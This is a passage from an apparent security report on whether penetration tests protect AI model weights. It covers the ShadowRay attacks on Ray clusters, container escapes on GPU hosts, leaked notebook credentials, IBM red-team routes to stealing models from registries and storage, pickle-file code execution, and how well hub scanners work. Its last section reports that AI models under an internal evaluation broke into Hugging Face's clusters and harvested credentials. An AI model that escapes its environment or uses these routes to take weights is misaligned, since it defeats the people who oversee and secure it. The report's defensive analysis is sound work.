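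The catalogue marked the entry "disputed", a label that does not indicate which side is right. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had been using the flaw, in a campaign that Oligo named ShadowRay. Oligo said some machines had been compromised for at least seven months, but that start date is uncertain because Oligo inferred it from records showing that the attackers' server had been accepting connections since September 2023. The first mining program Oligo noticed dated from February 2024.

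The size of the campaign is also uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of clusters, whereas *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 315 affected hosts that same month. The figures may be compatible, because one visible host can give access to a cluster of many machines. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it had a reason to prefer the larger count.

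Many clusters ran with full administrator privileges. Oligo found that the attackers could reach production database passwords, private login keys for other machines, cloud accounts, and Hugging Face tokens that would let the holder add or replace models. The attackers had also copied files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. They mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo says the models on these machines were within reach but does not report that anyone took one. The distinction matters little to a penetration tester, because the fourth condition concerns only whether an intruder could have read the weights.

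### Why a scan could pass over it

A tester who relied on a list of known vulnerabilities could have missed all this. Many scanners ignore disputed entries, as Oligo Security points out, and Google's OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities did not include this vulnerability at the time. There was also no fixed version to compare against, and the danger depended on who could reach the interface, which a tester can't learn from a version number.

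The databases have since added the flaw, but they list different versions as affected. OSV's current record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified in October 2026, still marks the flaw as disputed and names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitLab's advisory database lists all versions up to 2.49.2 and offers no solution. A scanner that used OSV's list would pass an open cluster running almost any version, while one that used GitLab's would flag a cluster even if its operator had isolated it properly. Releases between 2.49.2 and 2.52.0 are on neither list, although Ray first offered authentication in 2.52.0.

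A competent tester who scanned the right addresses and examined the services that responded would still find an open Ray dashboard. The dashboard is a web page that accepts programs and runs them, and anyone who had read a page of its documentation would recognise the risk. Censys found such hosts from outside their networks. Only testers who rely on looking up known vulnerabilities in a catalogue would miss them, and SP 800-115 already warns against relying on that method alone.

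Ray installations may be hard to find. The security company Field Effect notes that Ray is often installed as a Python package inside a machine-learning environment, so it may not appear in a company's application inventory. If a researcher starts a Ray cluster without telling the IT department, a penetration test scoped from that department's inventory would leave it out.

### Ray since 2024

After the first campaign, Anyscale released a tool that let operators check whether their clusters were open to the internet. Anyscale acknowledged that the tool can miss an opening if a firewall redirects traffic in an unusual way, and that it can't determine whether the program behind an open port requires a password. By default, the test comes from a server that Anyscale hosts on the internet. Operators can instead run the server on a network of their choice, which helps show whether an intruder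 already inside the company could reach the cluster.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), also at Oligo, reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* a second, larger campaign in November 2025 by different attackers using the same flaw. They put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some of those servers are decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is a better measure of how widely people expose Ray than of how many companies were at risk.

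The attackers spread through a cluster without exploiting a second vulnerability. They used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine, which is a normal function of the scheduler. Security staff watching for lateral movement, an intruder's spread from one system to others, usually look for unexpected logins or the exploitation of further flaws, and this campaign produced neither at that step. The attackers also kept their processor use to about 60 per cent and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring.

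Lumelsky and Elbaz found saved model weights on some of the compromised machines. On one server, a connected network drive held a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Again, they describe what the attackers could have taken, and the attackers were still mainly mining cryptocurrency. But this is about as close as public evidence comes to weight theft through a cluster, and the access required only an interface without a password and a storage drive that the cluster could read.

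Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, introduced token authentication, in which a user's software sends a long secret with each request, but left it off by default. A security firm promptly obtained a new CVE number for the insecure default, with a score of 9.3, but the CVE programme withdrew it within a week. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and conflicted with the earlier CVE number. By that reasoning, a product can ship without a password and have no CVE for it if its maker declares that it needs a safe network. A test method that counts only catalogued flaws would not count the missing password in such a product.

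A different Ray flaw was handled in the usual way. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that in versions before 2.52.0, a malicious web page could run commands on the computer of a developer who visited it while running Ray locally. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Because upgrading removes the flaw, any scanner that finds the package can identify it from the version number. Isolating the cluster from the internet is not enough if a researcher's laptop runs the same software and browses the web.

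The default has changed since then. According to the current documentation, Ray 2.59 turns on authentication for single-machine clusters, with some exceptions, and 2.61 extends this to all clusters unless the operator opts out. Upgrading therefore blocks the route that both campaigns used, but it protects less against insiders. All machines and users in a cluster share one token, which doesn't expire and is stored unencrypted by default. Anyone who can read it on one machine has the same access as every other user. Testers should therefore still check what an ordinary researcher's token gives access to, even on a fully updated cluster.

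### Containers on shared GPU hosts

When several teams or customers share a machine, containers often separate their workloads. This separation is limited because all the containers on a machine share its operating system kernel and GPU driver. Most operators of NVIDIA hardware install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to let containers use the GPU. The toolkit prepares each container as it starts, using high privileges on the host, so a bug in this step can let code inside a container escape to the host.

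Researchers found at least three flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit in 2024 and 2025. ZeroPath, a security company, summarises the first two. CVE-2024-0132 was a race condition, in which an attacker could change something between the toolkit checking it and using it. CVE-2025-23359 involved unsafe file handling. The third, CVE-2025-23266, came from how the toolkit handled hooks, small programs that run while a container is being created. Wiz, which discovered this flaw, reports in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could use it to gain full control of the host machine. It had a severity score of 9.0 and affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists privilege escalation, data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results.

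The information disclosed in an attack on a GPU host may include someone's model. An attacker who controls the host can generally read the files that its containers have open, along with the credentials they use to fetch more. Those files may belong to another customer of a cloud provider or, within one company, to a team whose work the compromised user had no permission to see. The attacker may not need an account if they can persuade a researcher to run a container from an untrusted source.

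MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23266*, includes a July 2025 CISA assessment that found no known exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as total. For a tester, these flaws are nearly the opposite of Ray's because they have undisputed CVE numbers, lists of affected versions and fixes. A scanner that can log in to the host will report them even if the tester knows nothing about machine learning, and a company that patches promptly would pass a test for them.

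Patching does not change the underlying arrangement. Three escapes in about a year suggest that there will be others, so finding out what an intruder could read after the next one is more useful than confirming that the toolkit is up to date. A tester can do this safely by starting with client-supplied administrator rights on one GPU host and recording which models and credentials are visible from there. If the tester can see only the job that was running, the company has placed its teams on separate machines or limited their credentials well, but if all the company's checkpoints are visible, a single future flaw would be enough to expose them.

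### How far the general methods reach

A general internal test would find many of these weaknesses, such as a dashboard without a password, a BMC that still accepts the factory password, or an outdated container toolkit, provided the testers start from a position that can reach them. These are ordinary weaknesses in unfamiliar products, and they may well account for most of the risk from criminals, who have so far exploited the simplest of them.

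To find other weaknesses, the tester has to know how clusters work, for example that a job submitted by one user may run with another's privileges, that an attacker can use a scheduler for lateral movement, and that a compute node should not be able to reach the management network. The software's documentation is a good substitute for experience. If it specifies that a scheduler must run on an isolated network, the tester can try to reach the scheduler from a researcher's laptop, a notebook server and another team's job. This method needs no CVE and works for software that no checklist covers, including in-house software if its engineers recorded their assumptions.

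Most testing firms can check firmware only indirectly, by comparing version numbers with the manufacturers' bulletins and checking that ordinary users cannot reach the management network. Establishing whether someone has altered a network card's firmware, or whether a GPU clears its memory between jobs, takes hardware specialists and usually the manufacturer's cooperation. A developer worried about attacks by state agencies would have to commission that work separately, since a network test that finds no problems is not evidence that the firmware is unaltered or that GPU memory is cleared.

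The general methods meet the four conditions only in part when applied to a cluster. They lead the tester to machines that answer a scan, but not reliably to the management network, the fabric between processors or a Ray cluster that a researcher started last week. They include almost no procedure for testing the trust between schedulers and jobs, which is peculiar to clusters. They largely meet the third condition on paper, since SP 800-115, PTES and OSSTMM all accept a missing password as a finding, but Ray shows how much a firm can miss when it relies on a scanner's output instead. The fourth condition is the easiest to neglect, because running one harmless program on a cluster already justifies the highest severity rating. A tester short of time may stop there without checking whether the program could have opened the checkpoint store.

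## Research notebooks, checkpoint stores and model registries

An intruder is most likely to steal weights from a research notebook, a checkpoint store or a model registry by logging in as a researcher or someone else with permission to read them. This works even when all the software behaves as intended. A notebook server runs any code its user types, and the notebooks on it often contain keys to other systems. A checkpoint store has to accept files from every training job and return them to researchers who want to resume or compare runs. A registry records which version of a model performed best, so an intruder does not have to guess which of several thousand files to take.

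An open Ray dashboard is plainly a weakness, but a researcher's account that can read the company's models may have that access by design. To report the access as a finding, a penetration tester has to argue that too many accounts have it, that their credentials are too easy to steal, or that nobody would notice if someone used one to copy a model.

### Code and keys in notebooks

Jupyter's developers built it for one person working on one computer. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), which examined security-related changes to the software around Jupyter, found that installations on wider networks or with many users now face common web application flaws, such as cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send commands to another site. The study counted 19 changes that repaired a failed protection mechanism in the frameworks that organisations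 use to deploy notebooks. In other changes, developers deliberately relaxed a control because encryption certificates or cross-site settings were too complicated to manage.

Repair counts include only flaws that maintainers noticed, so they can't show how exposed a typical server is. They do suggest that a tester using the OWASP web guide would find real problems on a notebook server, though a server with none of these flaws would still hold its users' keys.

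Passwords and access keys end up in notebooks because typing them in is the quickest way to let the code log in to a storage service or model registry. The notebook file saves these credentials alongside the code, so anyone the researcher shares the file with receives them too.

For its *Exposure Report* of November 2025, Wiz searched the code-sharing site GitHub for credentials belonging to the 50 private AI companies on a Forbes list, except the few without a GitHub presence. It found verified credentials for 65 per cent of the companies it checked. The search included past edits, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. Some of the keys were in notebook files. At one company, which Wiz doesn't name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models.

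The 65 per cent figure comes from Wiz, which sells security scanning, and it does not measure how often weights are exposed, because many leaked keys open nothing important. The single token is stronger evidence of exposure, because anyone who found it could have reached the models without breaking into anything. Wiz also lists types of key that common scanners often miss, including those for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. A tester using an ordinary scanner on a research group's code could therefore miss a working key. A test limited to the company's own machines would not cover employees' personal GitHub accounts.

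The account a notebook runs under also affects what an intruder can reach from it. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found that 91 per cent of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building models, had at least one notebook with the default setting that gives users full control of the machine. Of those using notebooks on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, 77 per cent had at least one running under a default service account with excessive permissions. Tenable sells cloud security, and its figures count an organisation with hundreds of notebooks even if only one has the problem. The Google figure probably matters more for weights, because the service account's permissions determine which stores an intruder can open from the notebook, whereas full control of a machine does not by itself give access to anything beyond it.

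Unless a developer bans interactive coding near the weights, as the draft SL5 standard would require, it has to assume that an intruder who takes over a notebook can run code with the notebook's permissions.

### Seven scenarios from IBM's red team

The best public evidence on these components comes from X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request. Brett Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* divides a training environment into four parts: the notebooks, the cloud compute (machines rented on demand) that does the training, the artifact storage for each run's output, and the registry.

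An intruder can find credentials and the addresses of other servers in notebooks. The compute machines often hold more credentials in environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. Storage holds the model weights, and the registry shows which of them to take. According to the conference slides for the same research (Hawkins, 2025, *Becoming the Trainer*), a registry entry points back to a training run whose files are in artifact storage. A company can therefore lock down its registry and still lose the model to someone who goes directly to the storage, so a tester needs to try both.

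Hawkins describes seven scenarios that the team had carried out in client engagements. Two involve MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and includes a model registry. Others involve SageMaker or Azure ML, Microsoft's cloud service for machine learning.

| Scenario | What the intruder starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notebook to MLflow | A data scientist's Azure ML login, taken from a workstation | Access to the MLflow server, using a password left in a notebook |
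| 2. Theft from MLflow | The password from scenario 1 | A copy of a registered model |
| 3. Code repository to SageMaker | A token for the company's code repository, found on a file share | Control of a training machine and the credentials on it |
| 4. Notebook start-up settings | AWS keys with full SageMaker rights, found in public code | Full control of the machine behind a notebook |
| 5. Theft from SageMaker | AWS keys with read-only rights, found in public code | A copy of a registered model |
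| 6. Model replacement in SageMaker | AWS keys that can also write to storage | Control of the server that loads the altered model |
| 7. Model replacement in Azure ML | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Control of the server that loads the altered model |

Scenario 3 works because many companies automatically fetch the latest training code from the repository and run it. Anyone who can edit that code can run commands on the training machine without an account there. Scenarios 6 and 7 exploit model formats that can run code when a model is loaded. None of the seven scenarios needs an unpatched flaw in the machine-learning software, so they could all work even if a scanner finds that software up to date.

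According to the slides, the research begins once an intruder has credentials, so it shows what an intruder can do with a stolen password but gives little evidence of how hard it is to steal one. Hawkins doesn't say how many clients were involved or how often the team failed. The examples come from car making, health care and finance, and a frontier developer may well guard its registry better than a bank guards a fraud-detection model.

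Hawkins also describes the work as coming from the perspective of an offensive security specialist, not a data scientist, machine-learning engineer or cloud engineer. This somewhat supports the general methods, because a conventional red team found these routes without a background in machine learning. However, finding them took a research project, which Hawkins says began partly because tools for simulating such attacks were lacking.

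IBM released a tool to fill that gap in January 2025 and extended it in June. Given valid credentials, it automates searching for models and datasets, downloading them, replacing model files and attacking notebooks across five platforms. The first version accompanied Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, which demonstrated model theft from Azure ML and Vertex AI. They wrote that public security research had not yet covered the use of stolen credentials to attack such platforms. If they think to check, general testers who have never seen a model registry can now find out fairly quickly what a given login can access.

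### From a workstation to a registry

Scenarios 1 and 2 form one chain, in which an intruder starts with a phishing message and then gains higher privileges in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and computers in many office networks. Any competent internal test would report this as critical. A test could also reasonably end here, because someone who controls the directory can reach most of the office's computers, which is enough to show the client that it has a problem.

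From there, the intruder moves to a data scientist's workstation and steals the login for Azure ML. A general test would report that credentials could be stolen from the workstation, but only if the tester had picked that machine out of perhaps thousands. PTES focuses on valuable assets, which would give the tester a reason to pick it, whereas under SP 800-115 it is an ordinary user's machine.

Azure ML runs in Microsoft's cloud, and the agreed scope may cover only the company's own network. In that case the tester would report the recovered cloud login without using it, and the client would have to work out what it gives access to.

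If the test continues, the tester finds a notebook in Azure ML that sends trained models to MLflow and contains the MLflow password in plain text. A tester who read the notebook would certainly report this, but a version scanner would miss it. Hawkins and Thompson mention an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-23382, in which Azure ML itself wrote credentials in plain text to some of its storage. A password typed into a notebook gives an intruder much the same opportunity but has no CVE.

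The password is correct, so the MLflow server lets the user in, and in the ordinary sense nothing has gone wrong. A general tester might record access to an internal web application, rate it as moderately serious and move on. A tester who knew what a model registry was would check whether the account could download the models, as Hawkins's team did, and would obtain all the files for one of them.

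A good general report would probably include every step except the last. The client could then sensibly train its staff to spot phishing and change the MLflow password, but it would have no particular reason to ask why one data scientist's notebook gave access to the whole registry.

### Read-only access is enough

In scenario 5, the intruder finds AWS keys in an organisation's public code, lists the models in SageMaker and downloads one. Hawkins gives two of Amazon's ready-made permission sets as the minimum privileges: AmazonSageMakerReadOnly, which lets the holder see what is in SageMaker, and AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess, which lets the holder read files in S3, Amazon's object storage. The intruder doesn't need permission to change or delete anything, whereas scenario 4 requires administrative rights over SageMaker and scenario 6 requires write access to S3.

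Read-only access is enough to steal a model, because anyone who can read its weights can copy them. Administrators tend to consider such access safe, which is reasonable for systems where the main danger is that somebody breaks something, and may give it to analysts, contractors and monitoring software without much thought. AWS's published read-only policy for S3 permits every action that gets or lists data, on every resource. The problem is especially clear in object storage, where opening a checkpoint and copying it begin with the same request, because there are only two fundamental operations, which Guo and Tomlinson give as PUT and GET.

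However, the S3 policy does not include permission to use encryption keys. If a company encrypts its checkpoints with a key it manages and lets only a few accounts use that key, someone with only the read-only policy can't obtain a usable file. A tester who checks only storage permissions could therefore report an exposure that doesn't exist. A tester could also make the opposite mistake and assume that encrypted files are safe when every researcher's account can use the key.

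Checking a company against control standards would not necessarily reveal the weakness in scenario 5. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights by role, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. A company could follow all of these sound recommendations and still lose a model this way, because the leaked keys belong to a role that is authorised to read it. An auditor would confirm that the roles exist, but finding the weakness requires a tester to try the keys from outside and check what they give access to.

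A penetration test can also miss these systems because of its scope. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that ordinary software teams usually keep sensitive data in production and use fake data for development, while machine-learning teams have to develop with real data. The model also exists in the development environment before it exists anywhere else. A company that follows the usual practice of testing only production systems would leave out its notebooks and checkpoint store, and quite possibly its registry.

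OWASP lists insider access, compromised repositories and weak storage controls as ways for a model to leak from this environment. It also notes that ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't explicitly cover the security of development environments, although the standard's general process should deal with it if the company lists model parameters as assets. The OWASP page describes protections but gives no procedure for testing whether they work.

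### Recovery files that are also models

In its gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpointing systems or access to them. It recommends treating checkpoint stores as high-privilege systems, with strong controls on who can read or change the files.

A checkpoint is both a recovery file and a portable copy of the model. For recovery, a developer wants frequent copies that any replacement machine can load without waiting for human approval, but keeping the model secret requires few copies and few readers. Hardware in these centres fails so often that developers see the need for easy recovery every day, whereas a theft may never happen. I therefore expect the permissions on most checkpoint stores to favour recovery unless somebody has deliberately decided otherwise.

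A tester can check whether a training job is able to read other projects' checkpoints. A job needs to write its own checkpoints and read them back after a failure, but it seldom needs those of another project. If all jobs share one service account, each can probably read everything. The tester can also try that account from an ordinary laptop, where it should not work, and look for undeleted checkpoints from finished runs. Hawkins recommends removing old model files and restricting which network addresses can reach the storage. The address restriction would probably have stopped scenario 5. The list of readers should include software as well as people. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among the insiders of a data centre, and an agent that runs experiments overnight may have the same access as the researcher who started it.

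Write access is worth testing separately, because an intruder who can replace a checkpoint may be able to run code on the next machine that loads it.

### How long a copy takes

The size of a weights file gives the defender some time to react, and a rough calculation shows how much. Take, purely as an illustration, a model with one trillion parameters that uses two bytes for each:

- The weights take up 10¹² × 2 bytes, or 2 TB. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second, so copying them takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.
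- A full training checkpoint also contains what the training program needs to resume. In a common arrangement, this is a more precise four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter. The file is then 14 TB, and copying it at the same speed takes about 3.1 hours.

These times assume that the thief gets the whole connection and nothing interrupts the transfer. At one gigabit per second, they rise to about 4.4 hours and 31 hours. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the running averages, so the shorter time in each case is the one to plan for. Some models use only one byte per parameter, which would halve that time.

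Even for a company with fast connections, 27 minutes is little time to respond. An alert has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to cut off a researcher's account, possibly in the middle of the night. Limiting the rate of outgoing traffic would help more. To stretch the 2 TB copy over 30 days, the limit would have to be about 6 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. That is workable for a checkpoint store that doesn't need to send data to the internet, but hardly for a system that many outside users depend on.

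The copy may not cross the company's network. In scenario 5, the files are in Amazon's storage, and anyone who holds the keys can download them directly, so equipment at the company's firewall would presumably not detect the download. A test that sends a dummy file out through the cluster's data transfer nodes would miss this route. A developer that keeps models in cloud storage therefore needs to repeat the test from an outside address with cloud credentials.

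### Whether anyone would notice

The best evidence that someone copied a file from cloud storage is in the provider's logs, if the customer has turned them on. AWS's *Logging data events with CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail does not record data events, such as reading a file in S3, by default and charges extra for them. These events are often very numerous, so a company that trains models has a financial reason to leave this logging off.

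Item *WKLD.07* in AWS's security guidance tells customers to log data events for storage that contains sensitive data. A tester or auditor following it would check the right setting without knowing anything about machine learning, but only if the company had classified its checkpoints as sensitive. The common standards don't prompt companies to do this.

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of machine-learning platforms. Hawkins has since published some for SageMaker and Azure ML. The rule for theft from SageMaker matches when one account at one network address lists the models, looks up their details and fetches files, all within 24 hours. It would match nothing under Amazon's default settings, which don't log file reads. MLflow also needs extra logging turned on before a security team can search its records for downloads.

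Even with complete logs, the rule will flag legitimate work, because a researcher who browses the registry and then downloads a model to evaluate it produces much the same sequence of events as a thief. The rule gives the security team a list of downloads to review, which is less useful the more legitimate downloads there are each day. It would be far more useful at a company where researchers rarely download whole models because they work with them through a restricted interface.

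A tester can prove read access in a few minutes by logging in with an ordinary account, looking up its permissions and reading the beginning of a file. No weights have to leave the store. Proving that the company would notice someone copying a model takes a separate test. The company can place a dummy model of realistic size in the real store, with the same permissions and the same kind of registry entry as its real models, and have the tester download it without warning the security team. The results to record are when the download appeared in the logs, when an alert reached a person, and when that person cut off the account. If the account still works when a 2 TB dummy finishes downloading, an attacker could have copied a real model of that size.

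This test costs more than an ordinary access check because of storage and transfer charges and staff time, and it may need the cloud provider's consent. The tests of exfiltration paths in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) are similar. A tester working from a vulnerability list would have no reason to run this test.

### Coverage of the three components

The general methods work better here than on the cluster, and they fall short mostly because of scope. They only partly meet the first condition. A scan of the office network will find a notebook server on it, but not a registry or checkpoint store that a cloud provider hosts. A tester following PTES would find both if the staff mentioned them.

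A conventional tester can test for the second condition. Checking who can read a folder or what a password opens is ordinary work, and Hawkins's team showed how far it can go. The established methods don't call for searching notebooks for keys, checking permissions on encryption keys as well as files, or trying to access the storage behind a registry directly, but a few more lines in a test plan would cover all three.

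On the third condition, a password in a notebook or a store that every employee can read would count as a finding under any of the general methods. The methods help much less with an account that has exactly the access its owner was meant to have, because no CVE or wrong setting identifies it. Even RAND's experts disagreed sharply on whether 20 or 200 such accounts is too many.

The fourth condition depends on whether the client has told the tester that the weights matter. A tester who hasn't been told may well stop at the directory or the MLflow login, since either is already a serious finding. If the tester has been told and the cloud accounts are in scope, a good generalist could follow the access through to a readable model in most of Hawkins's scenarios. The dummy-file test would still be needed to find out whether anyone would notice the model being copied.

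## Model hubs and the loading of downloaded files

A researcher who downloads a model from a hub and opens it inside the company may let an intruder in, even if nobody has stolen a password or left a service open. A break-in at the hub could also expose private models that their owners protect carefully elsewhere.

### Why opening a file can run code

A model in memory is a set of Python objects, made up of large arrays of numbers and smaller objects that describe how the layers fit together. Saving the model turns these objects into bytes, and loading rebuilds them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides file formats into data-based and code-based. A data-based file has a fixed layout, such as each array's name and dimensions followed by its numbers, and the loading program determines how the data is used. A code-based file contains instructions that the loading program carries out.

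Pickle, the format built into Python, is code-based. Most of the instructions in a pickle file do routine work, such as creating a list. Others can fetch a function from any library on the computer, call it with values stored in the file, or change objects outside the model. Pickle has these instructions because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling a function from the library that created it, but the format doesn't limit a file to such functions. An attacker can write a file that calls a function to copy passwords during loading, before anyone uses the model.

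Python's documentation warns against unpickling untrusted data, but pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3 per cent). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

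### What safer formats leave open

Safetensors and GGUF files store a model's numbers in a fixed layout that has no place for executable code. A developer that accepts only these formats blocks the most direct attack, which is to put malicious code in the model file, but the program that reads the files may still have bugs.

To run a model, a user needs both its weights and code for its architecture, and the standard libraries include code only for established designs. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that many recent language models have components that a configuration file can't describe, so their publishers supply Python files along with the weights. If the user turns on an option to trust remote code, the loading library downloads those files and runs them with the user's permissions, even if the weights are in a safe format.

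Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. They found that the hubs enforce security unevenly and that developers are persistently confused about what running remote code implies. They also describe how an attacker who takes over a respected publisher's account could add malicious code to a trusted repository. A company that had already approved the model would then get the altered version the next time it downloaded the model, unless it had kept its own copy of the approved one.

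As a compromise, PyTorch offers a weights-only mode that reads pickle files but permits little more than arrays of numbers and simple values. The user still has to get the architecture code separately, so the mode moves part of the risk to another download.

### Safe modes that were not safe

Some software is said to restore a whole model, including its structure, from one file without running hostile code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (September 2025) tested this claim in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They studied five popular frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). They first used the official documentation to work out what protection each one offered. They then manually searched the source code of the two mechanisms said to offer both safety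 and full restoration, Keras's "safe mode" and the scikit-learn library Skops.

Researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in Keras and three in Skops, all of which allowed a malicious file to run code as it loaded. Until then, nobody had registered a CVE against Keras's safe mode, and Skops had only one.

Keras and Skops both describe a model's structure in JSON. JSON can't run anything by itself, but these descriptions name Python components, which the loading software finds and uses. In one flaw, Keras did not properly check that a named component belonged in a model. In two of the Skops flaws, the software checked one part of the description and acted on another. Each product also had a flaw in how it handled other file types. Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for an older format, and one Skops function switched to an unsafe loader without warning.

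The maintainers have fixed all six. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, at first declined to fix the problem with the older format and told the researchers that safe mode was not reliable enough to be a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," the team wrote. The Keras developers disagreed with the refusal and fixed the problem.

Digregorio and colleagues compared 13 ways of saving and loading models and found that six allow a file to run code by design. Documented behaviour does not normally get a CVE, and Anyscale similarly argued that Ray's missing password was not a vulnerability. A scanner therefore won't report a research script that opens any pickle file with the protections turned off. It can report an outdated copy of Keras, which is useful because versions from 2023 were still downloaded far more than most newer ones after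 the first fix.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 out of ten with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and professional contacts, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere. The results still give testers a reason not to rely on interviews, because a researcher who says that the team loads models safely may be sincere but mistaken.

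### What a hub's scan is worth

Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. It runs several scanners, including a general malware scanner, one for pickle files and two from outside security companies, and shows the most severe result as the final label. Kaggle relies mainly on the isolation of its own notebook service, which doesn't protect someone who downloads a model to a company machine. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on the file format for security. PyTorch Hub fetches code from public repositories and runs it without automated checks.

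Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. To test whether scanning deserved that confidence, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an undisguised example of each of their six exploits to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the CVEs became public. Hugging Face labelled three unsafe. One scan never finished, so that file received no final label. The remaining two, both in the Skops format, were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face had introduced it.

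The scanners also marked two harmless Keras models as unsafe. Qin and colleagues later inspected all 21 files in their own sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. A hub that scans still offers more protection than one that doesn't, since scanning caught half of the exploits and the other hubs had no documented way to catch any. But a tester can't treat a "Safe" label as evidence that a file is harmless without knowing which scanners could read it.

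### Better detection, measured in 2026

A company can also scan downloads itself. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three free scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, grouped into families of near-identical copies. Of the 135 families labelled as malicious or harmless, ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67. All 67 were correct, but it failed to finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious families. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious families, but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless files deliberately used unusual loading instructions, so ordinary models would probably set off fewer false alarms. The unfinished scans are more worrying, because a hurried reader could take a report with no detections to mean the file is safe.

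False alarms arise largely because most scanners judge a pickle file by the names of the functions it calls, and harmless models sometimes call functions that attackers also use. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that looks at how a file uses each function. It simulates loading the file without carrying out the risky instructions, then has a language model judge the relevant steps. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO found every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged every malicious file it managed to scan, but also 28.7 per cent of the harmless ones. DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model. With one substitute it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with another it made no mistakes.

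Another approach is to open the file in a controlled environment and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) argues that loading a model requires few kinds of interaction with the rest of the computer, and that these hardly vary between models. The paper's tool, RE-MOAT, has a short list of expected actions for each framework and stage of use, and reports anything else. For example, it would report a model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local disk, whatever the model's format.

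RE-MOAT detected all 31 exploits in one experiment, including some for a flaw that was not yet public. In another, it loaded 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which proved malicious when the researchers inspected them. They did not inspect the rest, so it is unknown how many malicious files the tool missed. They also left out files larger than 16 GiB and about 10,800 that needed additional software to run. RE-MOAT has no defence against a file that withholds its malicious behaviour while being monitored, although the researchers knew of no malicious model that did this.

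The 23 detections also suggest that roughly one model in 3,400 is malicious. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of harmless files would raise about 24 false alarms for each malicious file, and one with a rate of 28.7 per cent would raise nearly 1,000. These rates come from different collections of files, so the calculation shows only the scale of the problem. Staff who see that many false alarms will probably learn to dismiss them. A tester should therefore check both whether the company has a scanner and what happens when it flags a model that a researcher needs urgently.

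### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A hub has to process files from strangers on its own machines, which exposes it to the same danger as its users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the upload-processing software to run code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then gained access to the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruder was OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation.

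In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and verified that its published software was clean. At that point it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

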